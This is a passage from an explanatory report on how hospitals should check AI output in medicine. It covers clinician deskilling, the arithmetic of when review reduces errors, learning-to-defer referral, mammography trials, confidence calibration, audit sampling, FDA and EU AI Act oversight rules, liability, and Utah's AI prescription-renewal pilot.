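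Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. Nineteen doctors took part, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations. In the three months after, this fell to 22.4% of 648 unassisted examinations, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

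According to Fortune (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that overreliance on AI was part of the cause. The study cannot establish this because it was observational and had no centre that went without AI throughout, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed. The later group also included more men, which raises the expected number of adenomas, and was slightly younger, which lowers it. The decline remained after adjustment for age and sex, but the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

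Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have been paying less attention on days without the software, rather than losing skill, because they had become used to waiting for it to mark the screen. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, and three months is a short time to lose skill built up over so long. The number of advanced adenomas they found, which are the most dangerous, did not change.

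Later research has been more reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets results from Okumura and colleagues as a sign that doctors learn from the software. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Yuichi Mori also co-authored the Polish study. The table shows the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

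| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors did better while they used the AI software. When they stopped using it, they did about as well as they had before, after adjustment for patient differences. The experienced doctors' rate hardly changed.

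This is evidence against a large and lasting loss, but it does not refute the Polish result. The confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. These doctors also showed no measurable improvement with the software, so they may never have depended on it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This study also lacked a group that never used AI.

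In both countries, doctors using the software still did the whole colonoscopy themselves. When a model takes the history, the clinician gets much less practice at taking one, and so may lose more skill than the colonoscopy results suggest.

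## Calculating which outputs a clinician should check

Having clinicians review everything a model produces may do more harm than good if they catch few of its errors. A hospital can work out whether review helps if it can estimate how often the model is wrong, what share of its errors reviewers catch, and what share of its correct outputs they wrongly change.

### When review reduces errors

Let e be the model's error rate, d the reviewer's catch rate and f the reviewer's false override rate. Assume that a reviewer who catches an error corrects it, and that a false override turns a correct output into a wrong one. For each output, review then removes e·d errors on average and adds (1 − e)·f. It reduces errors overall only if

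e·d > (1 − e)·f

Rearranging this gives the error rate above which review helps:

e > f/(d + f)

In an illustrative example, a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 (5%) are wrong. A reviewer corrects 8 of the 50 errors (16%), which is about the share of GPT-4o's hallucinations that junior clinicians found when they looked for them. The reviewer also wrongly changes about 28 of the correct outputs (3%). Review therefore raises the number of wrong outputs from 50 to about 70.

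With these rates, review would help only if the model were wrong in more than 16% of its outputs (0.03/0.19). If the model's error rate stayed at 5%, the reviewer would have to catch 57% of the errors to remove as many as they added (28.5/50). The 3% false override rate is a guess, but the result depends on it as much as on the catch rate. If it were 0.5%, the same reviewer would remove 8 errors and add about 5 per 1,000 outputs.

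The Chinese trainees who judged GPT-4o's examination answers had a catch rate of 26% and a false override rate of 14%, which gives a break-even error rate of 35%. GPT-4o got only about 20% of the full set of questions wrong, so review at those rates would have added more errors than it removed. However, the trainees might have objected less often if more of the answers they judged had been correct.

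A reviewer could always avoid adding more errors than they remove by accepting every output. The reviewer in the example does harm by objecting too readily for such an accurate model. If the model's error rate fell to 1% and the reviewer kept objecting as readily, they would correct one or two errors and add about 30.

The two assumptions can also fail. A clinician may rightly doubt a diagnosis but replace it with another wrong one, in which case the catch rate overstates the benefit. Many changes to correct output, such as rewording a sentence, are harmless and should not count towards f.

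### Adding harm and time

Counting errors treats a missed embolism and a needless blood test as equally bad. Let H be the harm of a missed error, G the harm of a false override and c the cost of one review, all in the same units. Review is worth doing if

e·d·H − (1 − e)·f·G > c

The next table uses the same illustrative reviewer and changes only how much worse a missed error is than a false override. To weigh clinicians' time against errors, we assume that a false override does as much harm as losing an hour of a clinician's time.

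| Harm of a missed error | Net benefit of 1,000 reviews, in false overrides | Longest review worth doing |
|---|---|---|
| Same as a false override | −20.5 | None |
| 3.6 times as bad | 0 | None |
| 10 times as bad | 51.5 | 3 minutes |
| 100 times as bad | 771.5 | 46 minutes |

A reviewer who adds more than three errors for each one they remove can therefore still be worth having if the errors they remove are much more dangerous than the ones they add. That depends on what the reviewer changes in a false override. If the reviewer adds an unnecessary scan to a sound plan, G is probably small. But if the reviewer replaces a correct diagnosis of pulmonary embolism with heartburn, the patient is as badly off as if the model had made the mistake, and G is as large as H.

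H also has to be the average harm of the errors that reviewers catch. If they correct wrong dates but miss the false "no recent travel", using the average harm of all errors will overstate the benefit of review.

### When the model and the clinician fail on the same cases

Average rates can mislead even when a hospital has measured them correctly. Suppose clinicians working alone would diagnose 80% of cases correctly. They would catch 80% of the model's errors only if those errors are independent of their own, meaning that the cases the model gets wrong are no harder for clinicians than other cases. If rare diseases or sparse records mislead both, the errors are correlated and clinicians would catch fewer than 80%.

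The table below is also illustrative and uses the same 1,000 outputs and 50 errors. The calculation assumes that clinicians catch an error whenever they would have diagnosed the case correctly themselves, and that they still change 3% of correct outputs to incorrect ones.

| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' accuracy on all cases | 80% | 80% |
| Clinicians' accuracy on the model's 50 errors | 80% | 30% |
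| Errors removed | 40 | 15 |
| Errors added | 28.5 | 28.5 |
| Wrong outputs after review | 38.5 | 63.5 |

Clinicians with the same overall accuracy reduce errors in one column and increase them in the other.

Both patterns occur in practice. In the Spanish test of a live assistant, doctors who could not see its suggestions made the same mistake in 40% of the consultations where its top suggestion was wrong. By contrast, *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* found that radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), while the model was better at detecting early scarring. A hospital gains more from combining a model and a clinician when their strengths differ like this.

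Correlation also affects how a hospital should measure the catch rate. Errors planted in randomly chosen summaries are spread across easy and hard cases, whereas the model's own errors may be concentrated in the hard ones. Clinicians could then catch a much higher share of planted errors than of real ones. The hospital can avoid this problem by auditing a sample of signed outputs and counting the real errors the signer missed, but this takes longer.

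### Referral

Under a *referral* rule, the model handles some cases and passes the others to a clinician. A department would use this rule to apply Rajpurkar and Topol's idea of giving some images to the model and others to a radiologist. Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’* reports that they would also have the model and the radiologist share a third group.

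The simplest rule sets a confidence threshold. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as asking a clinician, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% confident. A yes-or-no diagnosis needs two thresholds. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) describes a model that scores each case from 0 to 1. It answers "no" at or below the lower threshold and "yes" at or above the upper one, and hands over every case in between.

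A fixed threshold doesn't account for clinicians being better at some cases than others. Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects melanoma but often misses the kind without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at recognising those cases, the model should keep them despite its uncertainty. If the doctor is excellent at diagnosing some other disease, the model should pass those cases to the doctor even when it is fairly confident. In their method, called *learning to defer*, the model learns from the decision-maker's record as well as from the correct answers. They tested it with simulated decision-makers, some of them biased or inconsistent, and not with practising doctors.

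Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the rule that makes the fewest errors when all errors are equally bad. The model should refer a case if

probability that the model's best answer is right ≤ probability that the clinician is right

The model should refer a case to a clinician when clinicians are more likely than the model to be right about cases like it. If the model is 70% likely to be right about a rash and clinicians are right about such rashes 60% of the time, the model should keep the case. If the model is 90% likely to be right about a fracture and clinicians are right about such fractures 97% of the time, it should refer the case.

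The obvious way to apply the rule is to train the model, estimate both probabilities and compare them. Mozannar and Sontag showed that this can fail when the model is too simple to learn everything. In their example, an expert classifies the larger of two groups perfectly. A simple model trained on everyone tries to fit both groups and does badly on each, but one that concentrates on the smaller group and refers the larger can do as well as possible. Their method therefore adds "refer" to the list of answers the model can give and trains it to minimize

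−log(probability of the correct answer) − m × log(probability of "refer")

where m is 1 if the expert got that training case right and 0 if not. When the expert was wrong, the second term disappears and the model has to learn the answer. When the expert was right, it can reduce its penalty by learning the answer or by learning to refer.

A hospital that buys a language model usually cannot retrain it like this. It could instead leave the model unchanged and train only the referral rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) discusses this two-stage approach, along with ways to choose among several experts. Either way, the hospital needs past cases with a confirmed diagnosis and the clinician's own answer. These cases must come from arrangements in which the clinician answers before seeing the model's answer.

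Google's CoDoC learned when to refer an existing image classifier's cases to a clinician. It learned this from past cases, using the classifier's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis for each. Google DeepMind (2023) reports that on a large set of UK mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, without missing a larger share of cancers than the usual two readers. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false positives for only three of the five commercial classifiers tested, so the benefit depends on the classifier. These results came from past images, in settings Google DeepMind calls hypothetical.

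Similar studies suggest that accuracy depends on who reads first and how confidence is measured. *Collaborative strategies for deploying artificial intelligence to complement physician diagnoses* compared ways of finding signs of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe lung failure, on chest X-rays. Accuracy was 86.9% when the model read first and referred uncertain cases to a physician, and 82.4% when the physician read first and referred uncertain cases to the model. The model alone scored 84.7% and the physician alone 80.8%. Referring cases to a physician therefore improved the model's accuracy by only about two points, which could be due to chance. The model could decide up to 79% of cases without referral.

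*Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an estimate of the model's uncertainty to learning to defer. In diagnosing fluid around the lungs, this version referred 36% of patients instead of 69%, with the same F1 score (a measure that combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct).

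### What the mammography trials show

The best evidence on reducing clinician review comes from breast screening, where two radiologists commonly read every mammogram. The systems in that evidence all used fixed-output models that score an image for signs of cancer.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, the AI model's score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. Radiologists with AI support found more cancers, and *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a 44.2% reduction in reading workload. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed after a clear screening result, the best available measure of what screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The confidence interval for the change with AI runs from a 35% reduction to an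 18% increase, just inside the 20% increase the researchers had decided to tolerate. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

MASAI reduced the number of readers but always kept one. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), went further by treating low-risk mammograms as normal without any radiologist reading them. Radiologists read the rest twice with AI support. All the images also went through ordinary double reading, so the researchers could safely compare the two methods on the same women. The AI strategy reduced workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under ordinary double reading, but it recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which exceeded the trial's limit. The comparison covers only cancers found at screening, so it does not show how many both methods missed.

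*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) provides figures that fit the review formula unusually well. The German study included about 462,000 women. In the group whose radiologists used the AI software, it marked the 154,891 least suspicious mammograms as normal. Radiologists still read these mammograms, recalled 1,905 of the women and found 20 cancers.

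Reading these mammograms therefore led to about 94 recalls without a cancer for each cancer found. At the average reading time of 39 seconds, reading them all once takes nearly 1,700 hours, or about 84 hours per cancer. This is worthwhile if the benefit of finding one cancer at screening outweighs 94 needless recalls and 84 hours of radiologists' time. Many people would say it does, but a screening service short of radiologists might find more cancers by using those hours elsewhere. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the mammograms marked normal, detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read them all.

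The software also checked the radiologists' work by displaying an alert when a radiologist judged a mammogram normal but the software rated it highly suspicious. It displayed alerts for 2,233 women, and the alerts that radiologists accepted led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about one for every 11 alerts displayed. A second radiologist might have found some of these cancers anyway. The radiologists also chose when to use the software, which makes the comparison with unassisted reading less reliable than a randomized one, and some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software. Even so, the contrast with one cancer per 7,700 mammograms marked normal shows that a check can find far more when it is directed to the right cases.

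### Why a generated answer has no ready-made confidence score

Unlike a one-page summary or a paragraph of diagnostic reasoning, a mammogram classifier's output is one score for one question, and later tests or follow-up usually show whether it was right.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives a figure for the whole text, but this measures how likely the wording was, not whether the content is true. Suppose a model gives a 45% probability to the words "pulmonary embolism" and 35% to "a clot in the lung". Both phrases describe the same diagnosis, so its combined probability is 80%, but neither figure shows this. The phrase "no recent travel" might get a very high probability simply because it is common in medical notes.

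Another method is to ask the model how confident it is, but the percentage it gives is also generated text and may be no better founded than the diagnosis. Software can also ask the same question twenty times and count how many answers have the same meaning. This count is closer to a classifier's score, but a model that makes the same mistake every time will appear certain. Lopez and colleagues' filter for dangerous next steps worked on the same principle.

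A single confidence score works poorly for long outputs. If a summary contains 30 independent statements and each is 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is only 74%. A rule that sent clinicians every summary below 90% would send this one, although almost all of it is sound. The average across the statements would be 99% even if the one false statement were the patient's travel history. Marking individual statements for checking makes more sense, but it would still miss omissions because a missing statement has no score.

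Whatever the method, a threshold is safe only if the score is *calibrated*, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Suppose a model's confidence exceeds the threshold in 700 of 1,000 cases, averaging 96%, and no clinician checks those cases. About 28 of the 700 answers will be wrong if the score is calibrated, but about 84 will be wrong if the model is right in only 88% of those cases.

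Research on language models has begun to address uncertainty directly but has done little to test referral. The coloured light in Qazi's nudge trial showed physicians a confidence rating, but they still handled every case. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* describes ConfiDx, a set of language models tuned to recognise when a diagnosis is uncertain and explain why. In a test on 200 cases, medical experts did better than ConfiDx at every task. Its help didn't substantially improve their diagnoses, but it made them 10.7% better at recognising uncertainty.

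The same test shows how disagreement could serve as a referral signal in place of a confidence score.

| Expert's first diagnosis | ConfiDx agreed | ConfiDx disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Right (162 cases) | 148 | 14 |
| Wrong (38 cases) | 10 | 28 |

If a hospital had sent only the 42 disagreements to a second doctor, that doctor would have seen 28 of the 38 wrong diagnoses. The other 10 would have gone through because the model agreed with them. ConfiDx seems to have received the experts' input before giving its answer, so a model working independently might show a different pattern of disagreement. Clinicians also diagnosed every case first, so this arrangement would improve safety without saving them any work.

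### Full review, risk-based review and random sampling

A hospital without a reliable confidence score can still use what it knows about the case to decide which outputs a clinician should check. *Risk-based review* means checking the outputs that are most likely to be wrong or would do the most harm if they were. The alternatives are to check everything or a random sample.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 summaries cover short, routine records and contain 10 errors, while the other 200 cover long, complex records and contain 40. The overall error rate is still 5%. Assume, again for illustration, that reviewers catch 40% of errors and wrongly change 3% of correct summaries in both groups.

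| Policy | Summaries reviewed | Errors removed | Errors added | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Full review | 1,000 | 20 | 28.5 | 58.5 |
| Complex records only | 200 | 16 | 4.8 | 38.8 |
| Random sample | 200 | 4 | 5.7 | 51.7 |

With these reviewers, the benefits of review outweigh its drawbacks only when the error rate is above 7%. The rate is well above that for complex records and well below it for routine ones, so checking the routine records as well cancels out the benefit of checking the complex ones.

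If a missed error is ten times as bad as a false override, full review prevents slightly more harm than reviewing only the complex records, before counting the time it takes. But if a false override is again counted as equal to an hour of clinician time, a routine summary is worth checking only if the check takes less than about 73 seconds, while a complex one is worth checking for up to 47 minutes. The advantage of risk-based review shrinks if clinicians also find complex records harder to check. If they caught 20% of the errors in those records, their review would remove 8 errors and add about 5.

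Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, sort tasks by risk and complexity. They would let AI work alone on simple, low-risk tasks and require careful human oversight of every high-risk one. For tasks that are both high-risk and complex, a human would lead and the AI would criticise the human's decision, much as the German software's alerts did. Their scheme is a reasonable way to rank outputs by H, but reviewers don't become better at finding errors because a task is high-risk. They also cite research by Dai and Singh, which favoured using AI as a first screen for low-risk patients, as a second opinion for high-risk patients, and not at all for some patients in between. That resembles referral with two thresholds, where cases between the thresholds are uncertain and go to a clinician.

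Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Afroogh and colleagues summarize, supports basing review on whether humans or AI are better at the task. When humans alone did better than AI alone, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than humans alone. When AI alone did better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than AI alone. The experiments covered many tasks and ways of working together, so these figures do not predict the effect of review in a particular clinic.

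A risk-based policy should consider more than the model's confidence. In the invented case of the 58-year-old, the model might assign high confidence to "no recent travel", but chest pain with breathlessness is enough to mark the summary for checking. Asking the patient about travel is a far better check than rereading the sentence. If asking would reveal 95% of false statements and cast doubt on 1% of true ones, it would reduce errors whenever more than about 1% of such statements are false.

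### What a random sample can establish

Random sampling protects few patients, since most errors fall outside the sample. Its main use is to estimate the model's error rate, including among outputs that a risk-based policy leaves unchecked. Without a sample of those, a hospital might not notice that errors had become more common in routine, high-confidence summaries.

Finding no errors in a sample does not mean that there are none. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

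(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

By the *rule of three*, a hospital that audits n summaries and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. That bound is 6% for 50 summaries, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000. If the hospital finds one error, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

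The rule holds only if auditors notice every error. If they notice only a share d, the bound becomes roughly 3/(n·d). For example, if auditors catch 16% of errors and find none in 300 summaries, they have shown only that the error rate is below about 6%, not 1%. An audit therefore needs to be much more thorough than everyday sign-off. Auditors could, for example, compare each statement with the full record and then search the record for anything important that the summary left out. Since the sample is small, a hospital can spend longer on each summary.

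A random sample also provides little information about rare but dangerous cases. If 2% of summaries concern patients with a possible embolism, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. Even if all six are free of errors, the error rate for such summaries could still be as high as 39%. The hospital can sample more of these summaries and calculate their error rate separately, as long as any overall rate weights them by their share of all summaries. It also has to start counting again when the supplier updates the model or someone rewrites its instructions, because the earlier summaries came from what is in effect a different system.

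## Who is required to check, and when checking may be reduced

Laws, professional standards and contracts govern who checks a model's output, so a hospital is not always free to reduce checking of routine summaries, even if it calculates that the checking does more harm than good. The rules below mostly concern whether somebody is in a position to check, and none sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch.

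| Rule | Who checks | What they must be able to see | When | What follows if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US test for decision-support software | The clinician using it | The inputs, the method, the supporting evidence and any missing data | Before relying on the advice | If the software doesn't allow the check, it counts as a medical device. The test has no penalty for a clinician who skips the check |
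| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People the hospital assigns | The system's limits, what its output means, and how to override or stop it | While the system is in use | Fines for the developer or the hospital |
| US Federation of State Medical Boards | The physician | Enough to give reasons for following or rejecting the advice | Before acting on it | Possible discipline by a state board |
| Utah's prescription pilot, first phase | A licensed physician | At least the information the AI collected | Before the pharmacy receives the renewal | The renewal should not go out |

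### The US test for decision-support software

In 2016 the US Congress excluded software that meets four conditions from the legal definition of a medical device. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision without directing it. Its developer must also intend it to let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

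The FDA explains how it applies these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29. It recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by stating who the software is for, listing its inputs, and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out any missing or unexpected data.

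The FDA gives two examples of software that fails. One, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, lists follow-up options after a mammogram, but the clinician cannot see which information from the record it used or which variables most influenced its recommendations. The other ranks depression treatments but does not provide the full reports of the studies behind the ranking or identify the studies that best match the patient.

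Software that gives a single specific output normally fails the third condition, but under the 2026 revision the FDA does not intend to enforce its device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate. One of its examples is a tool that uses symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values to suggest several diagnoses, or just one when the alternatives are very unlikely. A clinician has to review and finalise the result. The National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. A model that has wrongly ruled out pulmonary embolism might offer heart attack as the only diagnosis, so the software's legal status could depend on whether the answer under review is correct.

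Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth condition because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. For example, the FDA regulates as a device a program that uses heart-tracing reports and blood tests to identify possible heart attacks. A tool for the 58-year-old with chest pain would probably be a device for the same reason, while a similar tool for patients who have been tired for months might not be. The FDA reasons, plausibly, that urgency increases automation bias, but having time does not guarantee a good review. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had more than twelve minutes per case, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

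The FDA's test for exemption depends on what the software is intended to make possible, so exempt software does not become a device because a doctor accepts every recommendation without reading it. Developers also do not have to show that clinicians catch errors, although the FDA notes that some may need to test usability. Its list of potentially exempt outputs includes summaries of patient data, so software that the FDA never reviewed could produce a summary containing the false statement "no recent travel".

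### What counts as the basis of generated advice

Whether a language model meets the fourth condition may depend on what the "basis" of a recommendation means. It can mean the evidence that supports the recommendation or the process that produced it. In rule-based software these are the same. If a program recommends a scan whenever a score exceeds 4, the clinician can read the rule and recalculate the score. A language model can give a reason for every recommendation, but its written reasoning may cite good evidence without describing how the model reached its answer.

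The FDA's guidance supports both readings because it covers evidence and process. It calls for developers to identify the guidelines and studies behind a recommendation, and for clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. Developers may use other approaches as long as a clinician can independently review the basis for a recommendation.

On the first reading, the basis of the model's advice is the patient's record and the medical literature, not the model's explanation. Clinicians can check these sources, and the developer has to give them access to the relevant passages. A doctor who opens the note about the long flight can correct the diagnosis without knowing why the model got it wrong. A persuasive explanation without sources would not be enough. The FDA also wants software to identify missing data, so a model that finds no travel history should write "travel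 history not found", not "no recent travel".

The FDA also recommends that developers describe the data used in development so that clinicians can judge whether the data represent their patients. This is difficult for a company that builds a product on another company's general-purpose model, because it may not know what text that model was trained on. The company can still test the finished product on relevant groups of patients and publish the results.

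Many companies prefer to stay outside device regulation. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, describes most generative tools on the market as "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by, for example, handling administrative work or following up on established guidelines. The exemption therefore gives companies a reason to build tools whose output clinicians are supposed to check, even though the evidence suggests that clinicians miss many errors in fluent text.

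### The FDA's proposals for testing and monitoring

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, the source of the two-axis grid, also covers how to test generative devices. The FDA says the paper is not guidance and does not propose policy changes or set expectations for the evidence companies submit. The agency is accepting comments until October 19, 2026. Formal policy could take years. Covington notes that the FDA followed a 2019 discussion paper on AI devices with an action plan in 2021, and key guidance came years after that.

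The proposed approach loosely resembles the way doctors qualify. The developer would first run a set of benchmark tests on the finished device, since testing the underlying model alone would not show how the product behaves. According to Innolitics, the FDA lists ten elements to choose from, depending on the device's use and risk. Some address familiar problems in diagnosis:

- whether the device asks useful follow-up questions and avoids settling on a diagnosis too early
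- whether its confidence is justified and it defers to a clinician when it should
- whether it gives consistent answers when someone rewords a question or changes the order of the facts
- whether the way it communicates encourages automation bias

The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic settings. It could run the device on past patients' data, or run it during real care while hiding the output from clinicians (*shadow deployment*). It could also have actors play patients, ask clinicians to judge the output on real cases, or conduct a prospective study, though not every device would need a prospective study.

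Shadow deployment can safely measure a model's errors, but it cannot show how clinicians respond to them. A device could pass the first four kinds of test without anyone measuring its users' catch rate or false override rate in ordinary work, even if its safety depends on their review. Comparing the device with a typical clinician, one of the standards under consideration, would not fill this gap, because errors from two sources with the same error rate can differ in how easy they are to spot.

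After release, the developer might repeat the benchmark tests, monitor the device for declining performance, and have independent clinicians review a sample of real inputs and outputs. The FDA also asks whether software could do some of this monitoring. It is considering whether stronger monitoring could justify accepting more uncertainty before release.

Early responses to that exchange differ. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, strongly supports it, arguing that a study before release tests only one version on one group of patients. Lenz thinks the monitoring ideas may require new legal authority. She adds that existing FDA guidance already allows a similar exchange, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make it. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomes the focus on monitoring because suppliers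 do not always keep their products working well.

How well monitoring protects patients depends on the sample size. For example, a device might produce 20,000 outputs a month when an update raises its error rate from 1% to 3%. Independent clinicians review 100 outputs a month, notice every error, and investigate if they find at least four. At the old error rate, this rule would cause a false alarm in about 2% of months. At the new rate, it has a 35% chance of triggering an investigation each month, so an investigation takes nearly three months to begin on average. In that time, the device produces over 1,100 more wrong outputs than it would have at the old rate. If the clinicians instead review 400 outputs a month and investigate if they find at least nine errors, the chance of an investigation in the first month rises to about 85%.

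### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate to the system and its risks, overseers must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice abnormal behavior, interpret its output correctly, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Article mentions by name.

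Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk. A developer or hospital that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies.

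Clinicians can know about automation bias and still be affected by it. The physicians in Qazi's study had all completed AI training, yet many appear to have followed wrong advice. A hospital could try to meet the awareness requirement with a short course and an on-screen warning. However, Article 14 also requires effective oversight, and a hospital would probably struggle to demonstrate this without measuring which errors its reviewers catch. The duty to provide "support" could also matter if regulators decide that it includes enough time for reviewers to do the work.

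Article 14 requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people remotely by physical features, such as their faces. It has no such requirement for diagnosis.

These requirements do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments effective July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of a use listed in the Act, such as recruitment. They begin on August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, including the law on medical devices, if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. EU device rules generally require this assessment for software that supplies information for diagnostic decisions, so the 2028 date applies to most diagnostic systems. The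 Act's list also includes triage of emergency patients, so developers of triage tools may have to comply by December 2027.

A general chatbot that a doctor consults on their own initiative may fall outside Article 14, because its developer did not intend it for diagnosis. As in the United States, the legal duties depend heavily on the intended purpose, even though the risk to the patient depends on how the doctor uses the answer.

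### Who is responsible for a missed error

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors. Its policy *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024) holds doctors accountable for their use of AI. Doctors should be able to explain why they followed a model's advice and should record their reason when they depart from it. State boards can use this policy when they investigate a complaint, but the Federation cannot discipline anyone itself.

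Michael Abràmoff, Danny Tobey and Danton Char (2020), in *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI*, argue that the makers of autonomous diagnostic systems should accept liability for harm their output causes when clinicians use the systems properly. Abràmoff founded the company that developed IDx-DR, the retinal screening system. A family doctor who uses it often cannot judge the image, so it makes little sense to hold that doctor responsible for the reading. The proposal does not cover assistive systems, for which the clinician remains responsible.

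One objection to the Federation's position is that nobody can have a duty to do something they cannot do. A hospital that makes doctors responsible for every error they sign off on expects them to catch all of those errors, which the experiments on fluent errors suggest most doctors cannot do reliably.

This objection works against a duty to catch every error, but negligence law generally requires only reasonable care. A court asks what a competent doctor would have done in the same situation. If most competent doctors would have missed the error, missing it is weak evidence of negligence. It can be reasonable to require a doctor to ask the 58-year-old about travel, because the question takes a few seconds and the answer could change the diagnosis. It would be much less reasonable to blame a doctor for missing one wrong statement in a long summary that the hospital gave them fifteen seconds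 to approve.

A standard of reasonable care protects the careful doctor but can leave the patient without compensation. If the doctor met that standard, the patient has to claim against the hospital or the developer. The developer may reply that it told the clinician to check the output. Abràmoff and colleagues' distinction between autonomous and assistive systems can then give developers a reason to call a product assistive even when nobody can realistically check its output.

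It would be fairer to assign responsibility according to what each party can control. Clinicians can question the patient, read the record and explain their decision. Hospitals choose the software, set the time allowed for review and can audit signed outputs. Developers can test for errors across many hospitals and correct them in the software. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive moves somewhat in this direction. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 and treats software as a product. A patient harmed by defective software can therefore claim against its maker without proving negligence, but generally still has to show that the software was defective.

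Removing all responsibility from clinicians would also be risky, since they would have less reason to do the checks that only they can do. But blaming them only for errors they accept encourages them to reject too much correct output. The Federation sensibly asks for reasons whether clinicians accept or reject the output, so a careless override also counts as a failure.

### Doctronic and the first 250 reviews

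Under Utah's agreement with the company Doctronic, physicians review less of an AI system's work as it completes more cases. The system only renews prescriptions, so another clinician has already diagnosed the patient and chosen the drug. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, the system reviews the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and either renews the prescription or passes the case to a physician. It covers 190 common medicines and excludes pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections.

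State and federal law would not normally allow AI to renew prescriptions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah waived the state requirements and that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme, warning that patients who renew medicines without an assessment may remain on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that in the first phase a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

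Becker's and *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) both report, citing Politico, that physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, after which the system can renew prescriptions in that class on its own. Drug Topics (2026) mentions the first 250 requests without referring to classes. The difference matters because the error rate that a review can rule out depends on how many cases it covers. The next table uses the rule of three to show the highest error rate consistent with finding no errors, at 95% confidence.

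| What the 250 reviews cover | Renewals checked per class | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Renewals in one drug class | 250 | 1.2% |
| Requests in one class, of which 72% lead to a recommended renewal | 180 | 1.7% |
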